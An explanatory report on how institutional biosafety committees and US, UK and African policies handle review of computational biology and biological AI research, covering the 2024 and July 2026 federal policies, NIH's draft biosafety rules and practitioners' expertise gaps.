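# Training biosafety committees and biosafety officers to review computational biology and AI research

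## What biosafety committees do and what computational biology research is

An Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) is a panel at a university, hospital or company that decides whether scientists there may do experiments with biological hazards, and under what precautions. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, requires one at every institution that takes its money for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have spliced together or made artificially. A biosafety officer runs the institution's safety programme, inspects its laboratories and advises the committee. Both jobs developed to manage materials that can spill, infect people or escape from a laboratory. Scientists now do a growing share of biology entirely on computers, and some biosecurity researchers want the same reviewers to learn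 to judge that work too.

### Where the committees came from

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move DNA from one organism into another, and some worried about what they might make by accident. They briefly paused the work, and in February 1975 a group of 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the conference recommended matching physical and biological containment to each experiment's perceived, and still hypothetical, risk. NIH based its Guidelines on that idea and issued them on 23 June 1976.

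Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the scientists had not asked for local committees. They preferred a central office in Bethesda because they did not want people at their own institutions second-guessing their protocols. But central control was slow, and investigators resented needing NIH's approval for every change to a running project. A revision that took effect in January 1979 began to hand responsibility back to the institutions. The 1976 rules had already created "Institutional Biohazards Committees". According to Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, "biosafety" replaced "biohazards" in the name in 1978, when the first biosafety officers were also introduced. The committees began reviewing human gene transfer in 1984, and many now also review infectious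 agents and other hazards that don't involve recombinant DNA.

Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the first rules had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who knew better how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become an epidemic pathogen. Without enough of that expertise, the drafters had made the rules too strict, and NIH later exempted many experiments and relaxed containment for others.

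The current edition of the Guidelines (NIH, 2024) requires a committee to have at least five members who together can assess the safety of recombinant DNA work. At least two must have no other tie to the institution. They represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, and a local public health official is a typical choice. Committees that review certain animal or plant work need a specialist in containing animals or plants. Members may not help approve projects in which they have a stake. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines but keep the minimums of five members and two outsiders.

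NIH requires an institution to have a biosafety officer, with a seat on the committee, only if its scientists work with recombinant DNA at either of the two highest containment levels, grow organisms containing it in volumes above ten litres, or use gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). The officer inspects laboratories, reports accidents and violations, writes the emergency plans for spills, advises on laboratory security, and gives technical advice to investigators and the committee.

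### An ordinary review

In a hypothetical case, a microbiologist wants to know whether a new dressing keeps out *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that many people carry on their skin and that sometimes infects wounds. She plans to give the bacterium a jellyfish gene for a fluorescent protein so that it glows green and she can see it under a microscope.

She starts with a registration document. It must give the source of the DNA (a jellyfish), the nature of the inserted sequence, the host (the bacterium), the vector (the loop of DNA that carries the gene into the bacterium), the protein the new gene will produce, and the containment she proposes. All of this information is about the physical material or the room where she will work with it.

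The agent's risk group comes next. This is a rating of how much harm the microbe does to healthy adults. *S. aureus* is in Risk Group 2.

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Usual containment for modifying the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None associated | Not applicable | Biosafety Level 1 |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Biosafety Level 2 |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | Biosafety Level 3 |
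| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | Biosafety Level 4 |

The biosafety levels in the last column combine working practices, safety equipment and building design. They range from an open bench at Level 1 to sealed suites at Level 4. Reviewers start with the microbe's risk group, then consider how much of it the laboratory will grow, how it spreads, how long it survives outside a host and whether the work will release droplets into the air. For example, NIH says that a laboratory may culture dengue viruses at Level 2 but should use a higher level when it inoculates animals with them. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

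The committee then meets to review the project, which a single member cannot approve alone under the current Guidelines, according to a comparison of the present rules with the draft policy (NIH, 2026). Minutes from one Virginia Tech meeting list 19 voting members present at the start, with five needed for a quorum, and record a reminder that anyone with a conflict of interest must leave before the final discussion and vote. Members check the facilities and staff training as well as the microbe. A typical entry in the La Jolla Institute for Immunology's *IBC Minutes Aug 2025* (2025) records a low proposed risk, training "verified and on record", Level 2 containment for the laboratory and the animals, and unanimous approval with the modifications the members had discussed.

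After our microbiologist gets her approval, she has to go back to the committee if she changes the host or the source of the DNA. The biosafety officer inspects her laboratory from time to time. If a student jabs himself with a loaded needle, the institution must tell NIH immediately; it has 30 days to report other significant accidents. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to post the minutes of IBC meetings on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

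All of this depends on having physical material to oversee. NIH defines the "initiation" of research as the introduction of recombinant or synthetic molecules "into organisms, cells, or viruses". Under that definition, the microbiologist could spend a year designing her gene on a laptop without initiating research.

When an organism combines sequences from several sources and has no obvious parent, NIH tells reviewers to ask what each sequence does and to assume at first that it will work as it did in its original host. Committees therefore already reason from sequence to function, but they do so for molecules that researchers at their institution are about to make.

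### Biology on a computer

*In silico* research is biology done entirely by computation, and much of it now relies on AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by using an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. Fine-tuning is a second, usually much shorter, round of training that starts from the finished weights and uses narrower data to make a general model better at one job. In an open release, developers put the weights online for anyone to download, often with the code and sometimes with the training data. Developers can instead keep the weights on their own server and let people send queries through a web page or an API (a channel for requests from other programs). They can then monitor how people use the model, refuse requests,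 or shut the model off.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) defines biological AI models as those trained on substantial amounts of biological data, such as sequences, structures or images, rather than ordinary language. The main uses of these models have quite different inputs and outputs.

The most familiar kind of computational biology research is prediction from sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A structure-prediction model such as RoseTTAFold takes the chain, written as a string of letters, and predicts its three-dimensional structure. Other models take a stretch of DNA or protein and predict its function or score how well it would tolerate a mutation.

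In generative design, the user specifies a goal, such as a small protein that binds to a given target, and the software proposes molecules that may never have existed. For example, RFdiffusion generates a new protein structure, and a second tool, ProteinMPNN, then generates a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, whose talk appears in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), stressed that researchers filter such designs carefully before testing any in a laboratory. Scientists have also used models trained on genomes to generate whole new genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria.

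Some models use the sequence of a virus or bacterium to predict its traits, such as which hosts it can infect or whether a mutation will help it evade existing immunity. EVEScape predicts immune evasion for viruses, which is useful to vaccine developers. Predicting pathogen traits is also the use closest to traditional biosafety concerns because, as Hanke and colleagues point out, these models can increasingly predict what scientists once had to learn by infecting animals.

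Epidemic models simulate outbreaks in a population, based on its patterns of contact and some assumptions about the disease. EpiCast, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates large numbers of people who follow simple rules, and researchers can use it to see what happens when an intervention fails. Models like this predate the current wave of AI and don't need trained weights.

Lastly, there are AI agents, which take in a goal in plain language and carry out a series of steps towards it, running other software along the way. An agent might search a database, call a structure predictor, discard the weak candidates and write up the rest. Connected to an automated laboratory, it can also order the experiments and use the results to choose the next round, and at that point the work is no longer purely *in silico*. (The word "agent" is a nuisance here. To a biosafety officer it means a microbe,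 to an epidemic modeller a simulated person, and to a computer scientist a program that acts.)

### Why containment does not carry over

Suppose that a colleague of the microbiologist wants to train a model that reads a bacterium's genome and predicts which antibiotics will fail against it, so that hospitals can choose treatments faster. Put this through the same registration. The DNA comes from a public database, as text. There is no host, no vector and no protein. The genomes belong to Risk Group 2 species, but a file cannot infect anybody, and no biosafety level applies to a server. The committee could write "not applicable" in nearly every box and would have learned nothing about whether the project was a good idea. (This one almost certainly is.)

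When a computational project carries a hazard, the hazard is information or a capability that the output gives someone. Biologists faced this kind of hazard in the early 2010s, when they argued over whether to publish the mutations that might let H5 bird flu spread between mammals through the air. No biosafety level could have settled that argument, because the hazard they were arguing about was the information in the manuscript.

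A laboratory can seal a room or sterilise a culture, but once developers release a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developers cannot recall them, add safeguards or see what people do with them. Other people can also fine-tune an open model on data that its developers chose to leave out. Steinn Sigurðsson of the preprint server arXiv told the National Academies workshop that online "the content is forever", and that taking something down can draw attention to it. Participants quoted in the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) also worried that datasets and models that look harmless individually could become powerful in combination, so that no single project would raise concern.

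A laboratory inspection would catch little of this. For example, Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, and his colleagues set their AI model to design molecules with properties like those of known toxins for a conference talk. An article about it was mistakenly online for a month, and people later approached Ekins wanting to use the technology for weapons, which he refused. He told the workshop that he had never been trained in dual-use research (legitimate work that others could misuse), and that nobody had reviewed the project because he owned the company. An IBC would probably have had no say anyway, because the molecules were chemicals.

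For a project that stays inside one institution, an IBC can probably wait to review a computational design until someone registers the work to make it. Stuart argued that a design on a computer is a hypothesis and becomes a biological agent only when somebody makes it. If so, any design that matters will eventually reach the IBC as an ordinary registration with a host and a containment level. This reasoning fails when the designer and the maker are different people, because an open model also reaches people who answer to no committee.

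For them, the main remaining checkpoint is the company that manufactures the DNA. These companies screen customers and orders, largely under voluntary guidance. James Diggans of the manufacturer Twist Bioscience described a test with Microsoft in which AI-altered protein sequences got past some of the screening systems. Hanke and colleagues add that developers could patch the software and that the altered proteins did not work well enough when scientists tested them. Screening is worth having, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

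Most computational biology does not warrant this concern. Hanke and colleagues write that the majority of biological AI models to date pose no substantial risk. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, made a similar point about *in silico* tools in general at the National Academies workshop.

An Epoch AI survey cited by Hanke and colleagues found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5 per cent of more than 1,100 models, but most of those models had little that needed safeguarding. Caution also has drawbacks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told the workshop that scientists know less than they should about the H5N1 flu now circulating in animals, partly because research on it has been so hard to do.

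### The recommendation

Hanke and colleagues, who work at Johns Hopkins University, want somebody to review the small remainder of risky models before developers train them. Their June 2026 paper is mainly a proposal for how such reviews might run. Their suggestions for putting it into practice in the United States include one sentence recommending that IBCs and biosafety officers be "supported through training materials in building expertise in assessing *in silico* research". They mention reviewer training once more, as one way to make reviewers' judgements consistent, but they do not describe the materials, say who should write them or offer evidence that they would work.

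Biosafety committees are an understandable choice of reviewer because they already exist, investigators know them, and they can stop a project before it starts. When NIH launched the modernisation effort that Hanke and colleagues mention alongside their recommendation, it called the committees "the front lines of biosafety oversight". Yet Hanke and colleagues also describe existing wet-lab frameworks as inappropriate for biological AI models, and the mix of AI, biosecurity and national security knowledge that reviewers would need as very scarce. Their recommendation assumes that the reviewers can adapt even though the framework does not fit. It is unclear whether training can prepare committees that were set up to review physical materials to judge what a model can do, or whether that job needs different people.

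## What the rules ask institutions to review

Neither NIH's biosafety rules nor the broader federal policy on dangerous biological research clearly requires American institutions to review projects done entirely on a computer. A federal policy issued in May 2024 encouraged such reviews, but its replacement, issued in July 2026, does not. The new policy does require everyone who applies for federal life sciences money, including people who only write code, to decide whether their work is dangerous and sign a statement about it.

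IBCs work mainly under NIH's rules, which deal with laboratory accidents. The broader policy covers research that could make a pathogen more dangerous or help somebody misuse biology. Institutions review that research through another panel, the institutional review entity (IRE), which may share members with the IBC.

### The voluntary clause of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three older policies and sorted risky projects into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern (DURC), legitimate research whose results somebody could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. A project belonged there if it used a listed agent, if experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes (such as greater transmissibility), and if the institution or the funder judged that it met the definition.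 Category 2 was work likely to produce a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", one that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading existing immunity. Institutions that ignored these rules could lose federal funding.

Computational work fell outside both categories. Section 6.2.2 of the policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee *in silico* research, whoever paid for it, if it could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. The institution would weigh benefits against risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and, where necessary, plan how to share the results and data. The word "directly" narrows the scope a good deal. A general structure-prediction model helps with thousands of designs, but it would be hard to argue that it directly enables a dangerous one.

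The accompanying manual, the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), stated more bluntly that the policy "does not cover in silico research". It then described a possible voluntary assessment, using as its main example a tool that predicts which changes would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or more likely to evade immunity. Investigators could ask the same questions about such a tool as about a laboratory project, and could choose full, partial or no publication. The guidance also suggested consulting the funding agency and the institution's security and IT offices, and acknowledged that best practices "remain under development". A committee that chose to do such an assessment would have had a description of the models of concern and a questionnaire written for experiments on microbes, but no method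 for determining what a model can do.

In May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defined as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility. To carry out the order, NIH ended support for such projects by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for all others until a new policy was in place, according to the University of Maine's research compliance page. The order also called for a separate strategy on dangerous research that receives no federal funding, according to an overview by the CITI Program, which provides online courses in research ethics and compliance.

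### The July 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and defines the term in two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

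1. enhancing the agent's harmful consequences
2. disrupting immunity, or the effectiveness of immunisation, against it
3. making it resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect
4. increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate
5. altering its host range or its tropism (the tissues it infects)
6. making a host population more susceptible to it
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

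Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. A project that could produce one of the outcomes and have consequences on that scale counts as "potential DGOF research". An agency may fund it only after a federal panel has reviewed it to make sure it isn't the prohibited kind.

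The drafters describe this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Instead of listing agents to check, the rules now define a biological agent as any microbe, infectious material or biologically derived toxin, or any component of one, that can harm a living organism or spoil food, water or materials.

Suppose the microbiologist with the glowing *Staphylococcus aureus* now wants to make a bacteriophage that kills more strains of the bacterium, to treat infected wounds. Under a literal reading of the rules, her phage is a biological agent because it kills bacteria, which are living organisms. Making it attack more strains alters its host range, which is the fifth outcome. Her project stays out of the category only because nobody would expect a virus that infects staphylococci to cause serious harm to society. Somebody has to make this judgement for every project, even when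 it is as easy as it is here.

Harder cases will depend on vague wording. The rules define research that "has the potential" for an outcome as research that experts would expect to produce it with a non-trivial likelihood. They do not define a "substantial" risk, although that word determines whether research is banned or reviewed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from a society of environmental journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

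Under the U.S. Government's July policy, an investigator must determine whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF research before she applies for federal money, and attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it might be, she and the IRE write a first risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. If an agency then wants to fund the work, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the prohibited kind of research. Both documents go to a new federal panel, the independent third-party review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Once the work is under way, the IRE checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. If the research ever looks as though it may be DGOF, she must stop immediately and notify the IRE, the institution's designated contact and the funding agency within 24 hours.

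An IRE needs at least five members with enough life sciences expertise to review potential DGOF research, and none may have a conflict of interest in the project under review. The policy encourages institutions to include IBC members and people from the local community. It is less clear about which institutions need an IRE. One passage limits the requirement to institutions that propose or support federally funded research with DGOF potential, but the passage on deadlines applies it to every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. Only the second wording would cover a small computational institute with no laboratory.

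Institutions must also train their researchers on DGOF research every year and keep records of who has complied. The rules do not require training for the IRE members who will review the researchers' work, or for the designated contact, an official who must certify every application.

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules may lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated can lead to the same penalties. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which connects a false attestation to the False Claims Act, the main federal law against obtaining government money dishonestly. In an opinion article quoted by Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI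 dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya listed accountability for evaluating and reporting risky research as one of the policy's three principles.

### How the policy treats computation

Under the policy, purely computational research, including building models or using them to design new agents, is "not prohibited" unless an entity of concern takes part. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy drops the 2024 clause that encouraged institutions to assess dual-use models, so monitoring has moved from institutions to this interagency group, which does not review individual projects.

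An entity of concern is a country, institution or individual on lists that the government will publish. Under the exception, the government will not fund life sciences research conducted in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or person outside the United States, however harmless the research is. A model that predicts the shape of a wheat enzyme would therefore lose its federal funding if a partner ran it in a listed country, even though a model that designs changes to a dangerous virus is not prohibited if everyone involved works in the United States.

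The drafters did provide for a hand-off from the computer to the laboratory. When a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent, the work would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research, and the plans result from *in silico* research, the policy applies. Imagine that the microbiologist's phage began as a colleague's computer design. While the colleague is only generating candidate sequences, he is doing purely computational work. When the two of them write a grant proposal to make the phage, they have to put the project through the two-part definition, exactly as if she had thought of the design herself. (They would conclude that it falls outside, and the phage would go to the IBC as an ordinary registration.)

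This rule is sensible for a team that both designs and builds. But the duty falls on whoever builds the design, so a designer who does no laboratory work has none. By the time an IRE sees the proposal, the design already exists and may have been online for a year.

### What a computational investigator has to attest

The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. Even an investigator who only trains models must therefore make the determination and sign the attestation when she applies for federal money, though it is less clear what she should write.

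On a narrow reading, a researcher who works only with sequence data can always attest that her project is not dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The definition covers research "with a biological agent", and a file of sequence data is not a microbe, a toxin or a physical component of either. *Washington Update*, from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, describes the attestation as affirming that a project does not meet the definition.

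The rules could also be read more broadly. Investigators have to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones. The definition of significant negative societal consequences includes an "information hazard", a term the drafters never define. "Not prohibited" is also a weaker phrase than the 2024 guidance's "does not cover", because potential DGOF research is not prohibited either, and it still has to go through an IRE and a federal panel.

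Two investigators could reach different conclusions about a model that predicts how a pandemic virus might escape immunity, much like the example in the 2024 guidance. One could reason that her project involves no agent, and attest no. The other could reason that the output bears on the second of the seven outcomes and that publishing it might create an information hazard, and send the same project to the IRE. The first investigator probably has the better argument, because the definition includes the words "with a biological agent". But if she is wrong, she may lose five years of funding. The U.S. Government also allows the federal review body to audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year. Until an agency settles the question, it would be prudent for her to keep a short written record of her reasoning, and to consult the funder if her model is at all similar to that example.

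Her institution has the same problem. It must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and its contact must certify her application as truthful "under penalty of law". Someone on staff therefore needs to understand a computational project well enough to say with confidence that it is out of scope. The policy does not require anyone to have that knowledge. A bioinformatician could sit on an IRE as a life scientist, but no institution has to appoint one. The federal review body must cover thirteen fields, from microbiology and clinical medicine to law enforcement and ethics, but neither AI nor computational biology is among them. The body may add other fields it considers relevant. The nearest field on the list is cybersecurity, which was not on the 2024 list for the equivalent panels. A cybersecurity expert can advise on protecting a model's weights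 from theft, but judging what the model could help someone make is a different skill.

### Deadlines, and what has appeared so far

Agencies are supposed to fill some of these gaps with guidance, but the policy contains two different deadlines. The opening section gives department heads 180 days to issue guidance, while the implementation section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue it to research institutions. The main dates, counting from 20 July 2026, are as follows.

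| Days | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 October 2026 | The federal review body |
| 120 | 17 November 2026 | Guidance from funding agencies to institutions; lists of entities of concern |
| 180 | 16 January 2027 | Guidance from heads of departments; an IRE and a designated contact at each institution; new terms in awards |

NIH has committed to the shorter period in its announcement, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and in a formal notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It seems to have missed that deadline. On 24 November, a week after the 120-day date, the running list of regulatory changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* included no NIH guidance on the policy and no mention of the review body, and it advised institutions to keep monitoring. One school's list could easily miss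 an announcement, but this one was current enough to include NIH guidance of 13 November on a different subject. Other agencies may have moved faster.

The delay affects the hand-off rule. According to the NIH notice, the suspension that began in 2025 will end only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Until then, if a laboratory wants federal money to build a computer-designed agent and concludes that the work is potential DGOF research, it has nowhere to send the proposal.

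The 13 November guidance covers the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the step at which many computer designs first become physical. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, recipients of federal funds have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The deadline for benchtop machines that make DNA is 11 October 2027. These rules will cover some designs that no committee has reviewed, but only when the buyer has federal funding.

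Searches for new federal guidance on biological AI should include the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that federal agencies now use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a simple program that sorts bacterial genomes.

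### The draft biosafety policy

NIH is rewriting the IBCs' rules at the same time. Its draft policy of August 2026 would extend the committees' remit from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins and prions. The draft covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" and defines laboratory research as work inside facilities at Biosafety Levels 1 to 4. A computing cluster is not such a facility, so the draft would still leave out purely computational projects.

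The draft mentions AI once, in its definition of a "novel agent" as one that somebody designed deliberately and that does not exist in nature. One example is an organism made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If the standard federal manual on laboratory biosafety has no risk group or containment level for a novel agent, both NIH and the IBC must approve the work before it starts. This gives biosafety its own hand-off rule, which is stricter because it applies to the physical organism whether or not anyone considers it dangerous.

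For organisms with sequences from several sources, NIH would keep the starting assumption that each sequence works as it did in its original host. Reviewers would also consider the risk group of each source and whether the sequences might do something together that none does alone. This makes sense for a jellyfish gene moved into a bacterium, but it doesn't help with a protein that a generative model produced from scratch, because that protein has no original host and no source organism with a risk group. The committee would have only the designer's prediction of what the protein does, and would have to decide how far to trust the model that made it.

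The draft would also change who does the reviewing:

- **Delegated review.** One member or a small group could approve some lower-risk work for the whole committee. NIH's list includes work with unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes, with modified Risk Group 1 microbes, and with plasmids (small loops of DNA) that carry harmless marker genes. The microbiologist's green *S. aureus* might qualify under the last heading. The full committee would hear of each approval and could take over a difficult case.
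- **Membership.** The draft asks for members who can judge biosafety measures and, "when appropriate", biosecurity measures. Institutions should appoint other people to suit the kinds of research they do, or bring in consultants. There is no mention of computational expertise, but an institution could use this provision to add it.
- **Biosafety officers.** Large-volume cultures would no longer make an officer compulsory, but the highest containment levels and gene drives still would. An institution without an officer would have to give the duties to another official.

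NIH would also make institutions responsible for training IBC members and biosafety officers. This is closer than anything in the July policy to what Hanke and colleagues recommended, but the training would be in "laboratory safety". The draft also lets institutions give an IBC extra responsibilities, including ones outside the policy's scope. A university could therefore assign computational projects to its IBC now, on its own initiative and at its own expense.

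The draft policy is not yet in force. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November, according to Harvard Medical School. The final policy would take effect six months after publication, and the current Guidelines apply until then. NIH asked for comments on "inadvertent gaps in oversight", so the draft's restriction to laboratories could still change.

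### Other approaches

The *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, explicitly covers computational work. It was last updated in June 2026 and applies to everything UKRI funds. Its examples of research that others might misuse include using AI and molecular modelling in work on pathogens or toxins, computationally redesigning genetic traits that make a microbe cause disease, using AI to design experiments without human involvement, and modelling how pathogens disperse through the air. They also include sharing data about sequences of concern and giving unrestricted access to predictive tools that could enable risky research. UKRI's statement is the only one of these documents to name open release as a possible risk in itself.

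British applicants must weigh risks against benefits when they first plan a project, look for safer ways to answer the same question, keep the risk assessment up to date and tell UKRI if the risk grows. UKRI only encourages independent oversight, for example by a local safety committee, although it can make a grant conditional on such a review. Its examples are broad enough to include a lot of harmless work, such as the model from the previous section that predicts which antibiotics will fail, which is certainly AI in pathogen research. But declaring a risk places little burden on the applicant. She describes the risk and how she will manage it, in proportion to its size, and UKRI promises that the declaration will not prejudice the funding decision. An American investigator has much more reason to hope that her work is not covered. UKRI does not specify who should have the expertise to check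 the answers, so British reviewers may be no better prepared than American ones.

African rules, like the American ones, focus on physical material. In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) reviewed biosafety laws, AI strategies and data protection laws from countries including South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and Ethiopia. They found that none of these instruments explicitly requires researchers to disclose that they used AI or other computational tools to design an organism or plan an experiment. Ethiopia's biosafety law regulates "transactions" such as importing, exporting or releasing a modified organism, so oversight begins when there is an organism to move. Nigeria extended its biosafety agency's authority to gene editing and synthetic biology in 2019, but Masisi and colleagues found no requirement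 there to assess AI models. The AI strategies cover innovation, fairness and privacy, but not the possibility that a program might design something biological.

Masisi and colleagues chose their documents for relevance and did not survey committees, so their review is evidence about what the texts require. Some committees may well ask about AI anyway. Masisi and colleagues propose adding questions about AI use to committees' existing forms. Researchers would then have to report when they used a model to choose a sequence, and a reviewer could ask how the model chose it. This would help only with projects that reach a committee, so it would miss investigators who work entirely on a computer.

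At least one American institution has made the 2024 federal policy's voluntary clause on computational research compulsory for its own staff. The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research centre in Michigan, did so in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), which took effect on 13 January 2025. The institute does not allow laboratory work on its premises with any of 95 listed dangerous agents and toxins, apart from narrow exceptions. Purely computational research on the same agents and toxins needs approval from the vice president for research protections before it starts, but only if the investigator can reasonably anticipate one of the nine outcomes in the federal policy.

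The investigator must name the agent and the outcome in her notification, and explain how the research might lead to that outcome. The vice president consults the IBC, the export controls committee and other experts as needed, and aims to reply within 60 days. If the answer is yes, the vice president, the investigator and the IBC agree on a plan that may restrict how she shares her results and data. She accepts the plan in writing and reports every year. If she violates the plan, the institute can stop the project or dismiss her.

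The Van Andel Institute's rule fits into a few pages and gives the IBC a defined part in the decision without making it responsible for the whole. Its list of agents also keeps the number of cases small. HIV is on the list, but a scientist who uses HIV sequences to predict which drugs will fail in a patient can proceed without review because she is not trying to make the virus resistant. The drawback is that a general protein-design model involves no listed agent, so its developer could reasonably conclude that the rule does not apply to her. The institute also based its rule on a federal policy that no longer exists. It can keep the rule, but the federal government no longer asks for one.

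## What biosafety reviewers know and lack

No published study appears to have tested how well IBC members or biosafety officers judge computational projects. The indirect evidence for an expertise gap comes from practitioners' complaints about the 2024 federal policy, interviews with virologists, the experience of a few organisations that have tried to review computational work, and an experiment in which experienced reviewers disagreed about laboratory projects. Most of this evidence suggests that the gap is real, but opinions can't show how large it is, and nobody knows how much of it training could close.

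### What practitioners ask for

In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, committee chairs, compliance staff and scientists met for two days at the University of Nevada, Reno, to discuss how they would apply the new federal policy on dual-use research. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed more than 200,000 words of transcript from 16 small-group discussions and two plenary ones. Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many did not know how to carry it out. One asked how on earth anyone was supposed to define "directly", a word that also determined which computational models the policy's voluntary clause covered. Another pointed out that researchers alter the host range of ordinary Biosafety Level 2 microbes all the time, and that reviewing every case would be a lot of work. (That outcome is still on the July 2026 list.)

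Participants were willing to teach the policy if somebody would explain it to them. "I'll train anyone on anything. I just need to know what to train," one said. Several wanted real case studies that showed exactly what the concern had been, because scientists would relate to them more easily than to general definitions. Participants also complained that the government was adding duties without funding them.

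Gillum and colleagues report no discussion of computational research or AI. A participant may still have raised it, since the researchers chose excerpts to represent the most common themes. They recruited the 45 participants by invitation through professional networks, so the group was probably more engaged with policy than the average biosafety officer.

The main professional association in the field, ABSA International (2026), surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and again in 2026 about NIH's plans to rewrite its rules. It reported the results in a letter to NIH that gives no sample sizes or response rates. An appendix lists anonymous comments with the number of "likes" each received, at most 12. The letter is useful for learning what some practitioners worry about, but not for estimating how common those worries are.

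Only two comments mention AI. One respondent wanted NIH to use AI and find a way to include it in the curriculum. The other wanted rules to account for future AI-driven synthetic biology platforms, where people may have limited oversight of how a product works. Neither discussed reviewing a project done on a computer. The association's examples of specialists an IBC might need include experts in occupational medicine, law, animal care and physical security, but none in computing.

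Respondents said more about overwork and the basics. One veteran complained that people now treat risk groups and biosafety levels as interchangeable, which they were never meant to be. Others described very small budgets and weak support from their institutions. Another said their IBC chair thought a single reviewer or the biosafety officer could handle 75 per cent of the committee's work. If NIH's draft policy takes effect and allows more of this delegation, some committees may gain time to learn new subjects.

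According to a summary by NIH (2026), members of the Johns Hopkins University IBC told NIH officials in February 2026 that IBCs should review research on emerging technologies whose safety is less well understood. They also warned that a wider remit could affect institutions with fewer resources. The summary does not mention computation, although Hanke and colleagues work at the same university.

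This silence is hard to interpret because NIH was asking about laboratory biosafety, and people mostly kept to that subject. But there is little sign that biosafety officers are calling for training in computational review. The recommendation came from researchers who study AI and biosecurity.

Even conventional biosafety has few formal courses. Officers learn much of the job through experience, according to one of the replies published in *Training More Biosafety Officers* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). For example, an officer who has handled many spills knows things about them that manuals don't contain. Hardly anyone has comparable experience with biological AI models, because so few institutions review them.

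### What happened when organisations tried it

Some organisations have started reviewing computational research for dual-use risks. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that designs antibodies on computers for military use, told an April 2025 workshop that Livermore was extending its existing dual-use reviews to this work. Most of its projects mix computation with experiments, and staff have to decide every day what data and models to release, often with partners in other agencies, companies and universities. But Brase said they "definitely do not have the tools that we need or the policies" to make those decisions consistently and defend them. A typical university has less experience of security reviews than Livermore and is probably no better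 prepared.

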